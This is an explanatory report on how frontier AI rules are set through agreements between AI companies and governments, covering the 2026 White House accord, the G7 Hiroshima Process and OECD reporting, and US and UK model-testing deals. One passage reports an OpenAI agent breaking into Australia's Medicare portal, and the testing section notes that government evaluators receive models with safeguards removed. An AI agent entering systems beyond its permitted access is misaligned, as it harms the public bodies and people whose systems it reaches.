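# Agreements between AI companies and governments, and whether frontier AI governance can avoid democratic scrutiny

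## Agreements between AI companies and governments, and the argument against them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train such models. Since 2023, they have worked out many of the rules for these models directly with the executive branches of a few national governments, rather than with legislatures. These rules appear in pledges, memoranda, testing agreements, contracts and summit declarations, and cover matters such as which dangers a company should test for, who may examine a model before its release, and whom the company should tell when something goes wrong. A coalition agreement is any commitment on frontier AI that companies and governments negotiate or sign together, whether or not it is legally binding.

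In one of the earliest agreements between AI companies and a government, the White House brokered voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023. These included internal and third-party testing against cyberattack and misuse, according to Vox's *The AI rules that US policymakers are considering, explained*. One of the latest is a one-page accord that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Congress passed no general law on frontier models between the two agreements, and much of the criticism starts from the lack of such a law.

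### Who builds frontier models, and why so few people settle so much

The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They rely on the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC and on the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, says nearly all of this industry is in the United States and China.

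"Frontier" has no fixed meaning, so whoever defines it decides which companies and dangers it covers. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, examines Google's definition, which reserves the word for models that could create serious national-security or public-safety risks. Google wants a special regulator for those models, but would leave chatbots and automated decision tools largely to existing consumer, employment and privacy law. Gondwe objects that a company that sorts harms this way is already shaping what lawmakers will look at.

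Governments have less money and information than the AI companies they negotiate with. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, which tests frontier models), it committed £100 million over two years. Chatham House estimates that the major private labs spend more than that in a single week. Regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate a frontier model themselves, the salaries to hire people who could, and the legal authority to compel disclosure. They rely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. The plainest reason for the agreements is that someone has to negotiate the terms of that access.

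Outside researchers are in a similar position. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) covers a panel where Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warned of a "tokenocracy." Tokens are the units of text that a model processes. Frazier argued that only people with access to enough of them, and to the chips that produce them, can do the research that would hold the labs to account.

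That explains why governments bargain with companies, but constitutional habit better explains, at least in the United States, why presidents and ministers do the bargaining when legislatures could set terms by law. *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes presidents who bypass both Congress and their own agencies and impose economic rules directly, using foreign affairs, national security and emergency powers granted by Congress or the Constitution. The causes it lists include gridlock in Congress and a Supreme Court that has made ordinary agency rules easier to strike down. Direct presidential action is also less work. American agencies must generally publish a draft of a binding rule and take public comments, but Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that this duty does not apply to the president and that courts review presidential action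 less closely.

Government by agreement and the argument against it both predate AI. *Transactional Administration* (2018), a law article on Trump's first term, examined infrastructure ventures and deals with employers to bring jobs back to the United States. It warned that when the executive acts through deals instead of rules or adjudications, it tends to dispense with process.

### Five kinds of instrument

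These documents differ greatly in legal status, though people often call them all "agreements" or "rules". The table gives their usual status in a democracy, with US details where they matter.

| Instrument | Who must approve it | Who can enforce it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the signature of a president or monarch | Regulators, prosecutors and courts; sometimes private people who sue | The legislature, by repeal; in many countries a court can also strike it down |
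| Treaty | The executive signs; the legislature usually has to consent before the state is bound (in the US, two-thirds of the Senate) | The other states; domestic courts where national law gives the treaty effect | Any state, by withdrawing on the treaty's terms; US presidents have done so without the Senate |
| Contract | The company and the public body that buys from it | Either party, in court; outsiders normally cannot | The parties, on the contract's terms; US agencies normally reserve a right to end it at their convenience |
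| Memorandum of understanding | The officials and executives who sign | Usually no court, because the drafters avoid binding language | Either side, usually by giving notice |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | No court or regulator, as such | The company |

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a statute, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty. The accord of September 2026, by contrast, has no legal requirements, penalties or agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding".

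Contracts are unusual among these agreements because they are firmly binding, yet the legislature is involved only remotely, through the budgets it approves and general procurement law. In February 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over limits on the military use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI negotiated its own agreement. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but inadequate. A purchasing contract is a reasonable way to fix a price or a delivery date, but it is an odd way to decide how far a state may watch its citizens, and neither the citizens nor their representatives are parties to it.

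The table needs two qualifications. First, a voluntary commitment can acquire legal force indirectly, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, though the FTC decides whether to do so. Second, the executive branch can act alone by issuing a binding order under an older statute, and such an order can lead to private bargaining. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks.

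### Accountability and legitimacy

Critics say these agreements lack accountability and legitimacy. Both terms need to be defined, because they are broad enough to cover almost any complaint about government.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on the European Union, gives the standard narrow definition of accountability. It is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences might be a fine, a veto or only a ruined reputation, and another body may impose them, as when parliament acts on an ombudsman's report. Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the actor is merely supplying information.

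The definition excludes publication and prior consultation, which are often mistaken for accountability. Publishing a document does not oblige any particular forum to examine it, and consultation happens beforehand, whereas accountability concerns what an actor has already done. A developer that posts a safety report on its website is transparent. It would also be accountable if a parliamentary committee could summon its chief executive, ask why the company released a model despite a worrying test result, and start the process of imposing a penalty.

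Bovens does accept that an obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. So a pledge with no legal force may still create a kind of accountability, but it matters to whom the company is accountable. Under the 2026 accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, a forum that the public does not choose and cannot question.

Even full accountability does not give anyone else control over a decision. It requires decision-makers to give reasons, as *The accountability of non‐governmental actors in the digital sphere* stresses. Democratic scrutiny requires somewhat more, because the public and its elected representatives must be able to learn of a decision, question those who made it, and change it.

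Legitimacy concerns why people should accept decisions they dislike. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, distinguishes two kinds, drawing on Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government "by the people" gives *input* legitimacy, which a decision has when it originates in the preferences of those it governs. Government "for the people" gives *output* legitimacy, which a decision has when it serves their common interest by solving problems they could not solve alone. A decision can have one without the other. For example, six executives and a president might privately agree on a testing rule that prevents a catastrophe, while a freely elected parliament might pass a useless one. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added *throughput* legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is open, efficient,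 accountable and consultative.

Scharpf also saw a problem that no single parliament can solve. Democracy assumes that the people who make a decision are roughly the same people who live with it. The German central bank's interest rate decisions could put French workers out of a job, but French voters had no say in them. Frontier AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. Even if Congress wrote every rule for OpenAI in open session, Brazilians and Kenyans would still be using models under rules made by representatives they didn't elect. Bypassing the legislature and excluding the rest of the world are therefore separate complaints, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

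### The critics' argument

Two essays from the weeks after the accord make the case most fully. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, published in Tech Policy Press, Mackenzie Austin (2026) objects on behalf of the American public. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, James Görgen (2026) is as much concerned with the countries that nobody invited. Neither essay sets the argument out in steps, so the steps below also draw on other critics.

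1. Companies and executive branches are settling consequential rules for frontier AI in agreements with one another.
2. They negotiate these agreements behind closed doors.
3. Legislatures neither authorise the agreements nor review them.
4. The parties gain from light rules.
5. So the public loses control over decisions that affect it.

Görgen argues that the accord matters even though it binds nobody, because it turned self-regulation from a bet the companies had made into state policy, with no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Where no statute exists, the pledge is the only rule, and it may also become the basis for one. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, quotes a line in the accord that its measures "may make sense to codify" in law.

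 If that happens, *Incumbent Advantage* argues, the signatories will have written the rules in advance and complied with them before anyone else had to.

A pledge can also become binding in practice when the government backs it with a threat. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* makes this point from a libertarian perspective. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A company that signs under such a threat is hardly doing so voluntarily. Austin sees the same pattern in the accord, which seems to permit safety meetings between rivals that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The morning after the signing, the FTC chairman, who had attended it, revealed an investigation of several signatories. On her reading,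 the administration can permit the coordination it likes and punish the rest.

The best-documented part of the case is that the negotiations are closed to the public. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on the day of the ceremony. Drawing on the Washington Post, Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken with him in the hours before. Compliance with the order would have been voluntary. The conversations do not prove that the three men changed his mind, but the public learned of them only through the press and had no way to respond to what the men said.

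Austin finds no legislative choice, transparent process or public vote in any of this. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, likewise wants Congress to set the limits on military AI. But the claim about legislatures is too broad. Presidents often act on powers that Congress delegated long ago for other purposes, which is a form of authorisation, and some American states have passed laws on frontier developers. The stronger complaint is that no legislature approved these particular agreements.

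The claim about light rules needs more revision. Austin argues that every financial and political incentive favours acceleration, and the abandoned order is consistent with that. But Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI* counts Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those pressing for more regulation and legislation. OpenAI also backs a bipartisan bill that would place outside evaluators inside the labs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A safer claim is that the parties gain from rules they can shape, which will sometimes be light and sometimes be heavy in ways that large companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

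The conclusion then depends on which kind of legitimacy is at stake. Closed talks and absent legislatures directly damage input and throughput legitimacy. Someone who cares only about results could accept both harms unless the negotiators' interests diverge from the public's, which is why the claim about incentives is so important. Austin cites polls as evidence that they do diverge. In one, 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation, and in another, 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development. These polls show a gap between public opinion and federal policy, but not what voters would think of a particular testing agreement. The word "loses" also overstates the change, since the public had little control over frontier AI to begin with.

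Görgen's wider point still holds after these corrections. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. By Görgen's account, it told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia was not represented at the White House lunch where the companies agreed how to police themselves.

Defenders have four main replies. Agreements can be made quickly, while detailed technical rules can be obsolete soon after a legislature passes them. Some subjects are dangerous to discuss in public, such as how a model might help with a cyberattack. Elected leaders also take part. At the G7 lunch in Évian in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Axios' *New global order*. Finally, a voluntary commitment can test rules that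 a legislature may later adopt.

### Six questions to ask of each agreement

Whether the argument or the replies hold will vary from one agreement to the next, so the same six questions apply to every case:

- Who took part?
- What did they publish?
- What legal authority did they have?
- What did the legislature do?
- Who enforces the result?
- Who was affected but absent?

The US Senate's "AI Insight Forums" of 2023 are an example of a legislature itself meeting behind closed doors. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes nine meetings that gave technology executives exceptional access to senators, without the public or the press present. The Senate released no comprehensive record of the meetings, though a later report stressed new funding for AI. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the plan at the time, and had asked in vain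 for open meetings and for attention to people directly affected by badly designed AI systems. Senators needed no special legal authority to hold the meetings, which could bind nobody. None of the bills that Hickok and Rotenberg list, on matters such as deceptive AI in elections and safeguards for high-risk systems, passed, so there was nothing to enforce. They think the secrecy contributed to the bills' failure. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader who convened the forums, blamed Republicans for walking away.

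## The G7's Hiroshima Process, 2023 to 2025

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to agree on voluntary guidelines for companies that develop advanced AI, and to have those companies report publicly on how they follow them. Anyone can read the guidelines and the companies' reports, unlike the discussions in the Senate's forums, which left little public record. The process is therefore a good test of what publication achieves when nobody can enforce anything.

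### How the G7 works

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The group has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no power to make law. The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it hosts the annual leaders' summit and sets the agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026.

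Each G7 leader appoints a personal representative, known as a sherpa. The sherpas negotiate the summit's communiqué in private over several months, and the leaders settle any remaining disputes. The G7 has no parliamentary assembly that could amend or reject the result. The speakers of the members' lower houses meet each year, but they have no vote on the communiqué. A communiqué changes the law only if a member government or its legislature separately acts on it.

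### The principles and the code of conduct

At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which RTÉ said would cover issues from copyright to disinformation. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) that the ministers adopted a statement on 7 September at a video meeting scheduled for one hour. By mid-October the ministers had agreed eleven draft principles, and on 30 October the leaders endorsed the final principles and a code of conduct for developers.

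The two documents have almost identical headings, but the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* goes into more detail. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release for risks such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and discrimination. They should also publish the capabilities and limits of each significant new system, share information about incidents, disclose how they manage risk, and protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Other actions cover watermarks, safety research, technical standards, personal data, copyright, and work on problems such as climate change.

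That is a fairly serious list for 2023, but "as appropriate" and "where feasible" qualify much of it. The G7 also presented the code as a stopgap, for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". EU legislators were already finishing one such approach, the binding AI Act, when the G7 leaders signed. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) described the code as a complement to the Act.

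### Who had a say in the texts

The public could comment on the principles, but only briefly and late. The Commission opened a survey on 13 October 2023, after ministers had agreed the draft, and Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles* gives 20 October as its closing date. The leaders endorsed the final text ten days later. *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, which Davies wrote for the campaign group Connected by Data, proposed an additional principle that companies involve affected communities in governance and oversight. The final text still had eleven principles, and none of them includes this proposal.

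The leaders did order a wider consultation on the fuller policy package that ministers completed that December. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) directs ministers to consult governments, academia, civil society and the private sector, including in developing countries, but does not list parliaments.

Companies had a larger role in deciding how the G7 would monitor the code. In March 2024, ministers gave this job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body best known for economic statistics and policy advice. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped shape the OECD's questionnaire. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) Fourteen are companies or divisions of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,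 Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The other three are a German research centre, a French testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit.

Twenty organisations from ten countries then tried out a draft of the reporting form in the summer of 2024. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes them as developers, start-ups, research and academic bodies, and compliance and auditing firms. The form was meant to hold these same organisations to account, and none of them was a parliamentary body. It was still sensible to check that the organisations filling in the form could answer its questions.

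### What a company reports, and what happens if it doesn't

The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven areas:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its information
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it labels AI-generated content
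- what safety research it funds
- how its work benefits society

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete. It publishes each report in full. Its staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true.

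A company that never reports faces no penalty and is simply not listed on an OECD webpage. A company that does report can lose its listing if it misses a year, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with what it wrote. The OECD does not check the substance of reports, so someone else would have to discover the inconsistency. In Bovens's terms, this is very thin accountability, because the OECD can ask for more information and then, at most, remove the listing.

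It is also unclear who reads the reports. Ema and her co-authors interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, and found them writing for five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own colleagues. Many valued the exercise mainly because it made departments talk to one another. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 people in the AI field. About half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among the general public is presumably lower.

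### Who has reported

The table's first group comes from the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the others come from the OECD's list of reports as it stood on 30 November 2026.

| When | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of April 2025 | 19 | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, KYP.ai, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce, SoftBank, TELUS, West Lake research & education service |
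| May to December 2025 | 6 | ABEJA, Amazon, Hitachi, Infosys, Milestone, TELUS Digital |
| 2026, reporting again | 16 | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS, and a US entry with no name, probably Google |
| 2026, for the first time | 19 | Artefact, By My Side Labs, Cognisant, Cohere, Criteo, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Felaris Global, Jus Mundi, Karavela, League, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, OpenText, RATP, SUHUL, Ubie, Zaion |

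Companies mostly kept their initial promises. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 that committed at the launch to take part. Twelve reported in April 2025, and Amazon followed in October. The record since then is weaker. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had passed the twelve-month limit without reporting again. Meta helped to shape the questionnaire but has never answered it. The French developer Mistral AI also helped to shape it and had not reported by November either, although OECD (2026) lists it among the more than 50 organisations that have pledged to use version 2.0 of the framework, released in May 2026.

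The total rose from 25 to 35 in a year, but this is poor evidence of better oversight of frontier models. The G7 wrote its code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the newer reporters include the Paris public transport operator, and a Korean preparatory school has reported twice. The change is deliberate, because the OECD designed version 2.0 to attract small and medium-sized businesses. Wider participation may well spread good habits among companies that use AI, but it has little bearing on whether a laboratory tests a dangerous model properly.

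### Can outsiders check anything?

Defenders of the framework can point out that named companies have publicly answered the same questions and attested to their answers, so journalists, customers and rivals can later compare those answers with what the companies did. In the United States, the FTC might treat a false answer as deceptive. Critics reply that the companies choose what to report.

OECD (2025) finds that many organisations are developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An earlier OECD summary, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, reported that companies disclosed information about training data inconsistently and that only a few large companies had adopted technical tools for labelling AI content. Both analyses rely on what the companies wrote, which nobody had verified.

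Bogen and her colleagues took a more critical view of 24 of the reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with material on specific models, and one concentrated on its models, so companies often cannot be compared. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which encourages companies to answer yes. For instance, companies confirmed that they had privacy policies but wrote little about how they keep personal details out of training data. Most did not distinguish current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates.

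The most important finding for frontier governance is that some model developers wrote at length about their procedures but stayed vague about how these work in practice, while others mainly supplied links to documents they had already published. Bogen and her colleagues conclude that the companies with the most resources and under the heaviest scrutiny may give the least detail. The Brookings Institution, which takes donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, published their study, and one co-author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. Those ties would more likely soften the study's criticism of the companies than lead to unfounded criticism.

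Outsiders can check a report only if its claims are specific enough to be false and they have access to the facts. A company can truthfully say "We test our models for dangerous capabilities before release" whether it tests for three months or for an afternoon. On the evidence so far, most of the reports are not specific enough, and the OECD's procedure does not give outsiders access to the facts. The critics are therefore mostly right about frontier models. The defence still holds to a modest extent, because anyone can see which companies declined to report and can compare one year's answers with the next.

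The questions could be sharper, but a voluntary scheme makes that hard. When Ema and her co-authors showed a sample ranking of the reports to a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The researchers themselves came to oppose simple rankings because they thought rankings would discourage companies from taking part. They are probably right about that. The scheme's weakness is that it can be only as demanding as companies will tolerate, even though comparing them is one of its stated purposes.

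### Kananaskis, June 2025

Two months after the first reports came in, the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada and said little about frontier safety. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, note that the leaders' statement on AI often used words such as "growth", "prosperity" and "competitiveness". The statement's main initiatives were a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap to help smaller businesses adopt it.

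Shamir and Khullar, analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, see this as part of a wider turn from safety towards innovation, national self-reliance and competition. The EU had withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, and Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes. The analysts suggest that rapid progress in AI and the race to build data centres led governments to compete for the economic gains. They consider this short-sighted, because stolen models and AI-assisted weapons would threaten every member, and no member would lose a competitive advantage by taking part in joint research or sharing intelligence.

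They offer the explanation tentatively, and a simpler one fits the same facts. G7 texts need every leader's consent, so one reluctant government can keep a subject out. The new American administration had already dropped several of its predecessor's AI policies.

The Hiroshima Process survived, but its role changed. The G7 had introduced its guidelines as a stopgap until regulation arrived, and now used them to help promote AI adoption. The Kananaskis roadmap relied on the process "to foster trust", as quoted in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the advocacy group that Hickok and Rotenberg lead. Two weeks before the summit, CAIDP had welcomed the companies' reports but urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. The leaders took up AI governance again a year later, at Évian, with company executives joining the discussion.

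### The six questions

Ministers, sherpas and OECD officials took part throughout, and companies joined them to design the reporting. The G7 published its final texts and one draft, and the OECD publishes the reports, but the negotiations between governments remain private. The G7 created no legal duties, so it needed no legal authority and nobody enforces the code, although the OECD can remove a listing.

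No legislature had to approve any of the texts, and parliaments that wanted binding rules had to write them separately. The EU's parliament did so in the AI Act, and Japan's passed an AI law in May 2025. The process did not prevent either from legislating, but it is harder to tell whether the voluntary code made other legislatures feel less need to legislate.

Most of the world had no part in the drafting. Japan set up a "Friends Group" in May 2024 for countries that support the process, and by March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions, but they were endorsing a code the G7 had already finished. According to Bogen and her colleagues, the OECD's eligibility rules barred organisations from 13 of those countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, from submitting reports. People harmed by AI systems also have no role in the process, wherever they live. Before the leaders signed,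 Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, warned on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that the principles would give such people no regulator to complain to and no right to go to court.

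## Model-testing agreements with the US and UK governments

The American and British governments test AI models, unlike the OECD, which publishes what companies write about their models. Since 2024 the largest American developers have agreed to let US officials examine new models before release, and British officials have had similar access. This testing can give a government facts that no questionnaire would produce. How much the public learns depends on what the agreements contain and who sees the results.

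The US body that tests models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart, UK AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

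### How a test works

The outline of an American test comes from two official announcements, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* of August 2024 and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* of May 2026. The sequence is roughly this:

1. The company gives CAISI access to a major new model before its public release.
2. The company often supplies a version with reduced or removed safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.
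3. CAISI's staff test what the model can do, sometimes in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.
4. CAISI gives the company feedback and may suggest improvements.
5. The company decides what to change and when to release the model.
6. CAISI can continue testing after the release.

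Removing the safeguards helps testers determine whether a model that refuses to help with a pathogen lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it. Users often find ways around safeguards, so testers need to know what the model could do without them. This means testers sometimes handle a more dangerous system than the one the public will get.

NIST does not say in either announcement how long the access period lasts, or whether testers receive the model weights or can only send prompts to the company's servers. These details matter because a team with a few days and only prompt access could easily miss something that a team with a month and the weights would find.

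An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit models voluntarily for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The 30 days is a maximum, so a company that submits its model a week before that release still does what the order asks. The order also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests for deciding which models the order covers.

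CAISI has no disclosed power to delay a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as non-binding, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". The administration has other means of delay. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and it used export controls against Anthropic. CAISI had tested the models, but it was only peripherally involved in those decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also notes that no federal official or company has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

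### The American agreements

NIST announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, and agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

NIST wrote in May 2026 that the new agreements "build on previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not identify any clause that had changed or name the partners, which were almost certainly OpenAI and Anthropic.

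The two announcements suggest a change in priorities. In 2024 NIST emphasised research on safety risks and promised to give the companies feedback, working closely with the British institute. In 2026 it emphasised national security, classified testing and "the state of international AI competition". The later announcement does not contain the word "safety" or mention Britain. Still, a press release is weak evidence of what an agreement requires, and the companies may still have all their earlier obligations.

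Both announcements summarise the agreements but do not include their full text. The public therefore knows which companies signed and roughly what they agreed to, but not how long the agreements last, what happens if a company withholds a model, or with whom CAISI may share its findings.

Even the 2026 summary became harder to find within a week, when the Commerce Department took the announcement off its website without immediate explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* later cited unnamed sources who said White House officials wanted the page removed while they completed the executive order. It also reports that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments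 while the government implemented the order. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The order also required a framework for testing models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had finished it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it.

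Members of Congress and a campaign group have tried to find out more. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models and gave it 30 days to reply. AP reports that Congress also began asking that month why CAISI had stopped publishing.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Hale (2026) covered the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. The White House cyber office still declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

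In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told AP that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought the move might bring it influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders would struggle to tell without published assessments.

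### The British memoranda

Britain has published the full text of its memoranda with four developers. The table gives their main clauses, in order of publication.

| Company | Security and testing | Public services | Infrastructure and research | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continue joint research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | Explore AI tools that help people find government information and services | Help secure the AI supply chain; support start-ups and universities | Use Anthropic's figures on how people use its models |
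| Cohere, June 2025 | Possible research with UK AISI on risks and safeguards | Explore tools for civil servants; exchange good practice on AI in defence | Give research fellows access to Cohere's models | Improve data analysis in fields such as health |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI | Look for uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a role in AI Growth Zones, the government's chosen sites for data centres | No specific clause |
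| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for UK AISI | Explore a "Gemini for Government"; develop a Gemini based on England's national curriculum | Support automated laboratories; give British scientists priority access to research models | Obey privacy law; exchange no personal data without a separate agreement |

All four agreements are voluntary and not legally binding. Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has a fixed term, of 36 months. It is also the only one that expressly rules out financial commitments.

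These documents contain very little about testing, although they look like the public counterpart of the unpublished American agreements. Only Google DeepMind's promises UK AISI "priority" access to models, and it does not define "priority" or mention a date before release. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) refers to a partnership that Anthropic already had with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) likewise mentions an "existing partnership", which the two sides may expand. Neither gives the partnership's terms. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) only raises the possibility of research with the institute.

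Google DeepMind also has a separate memorandum with UK AISI on safety and security research, which the company announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*, it covers joint publications and access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas. The memorandum on DSIT's website does not include those terms. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) similarly only summarises the "key elements" of the agreement that the British and American governments made between their own institutes in April 2024.

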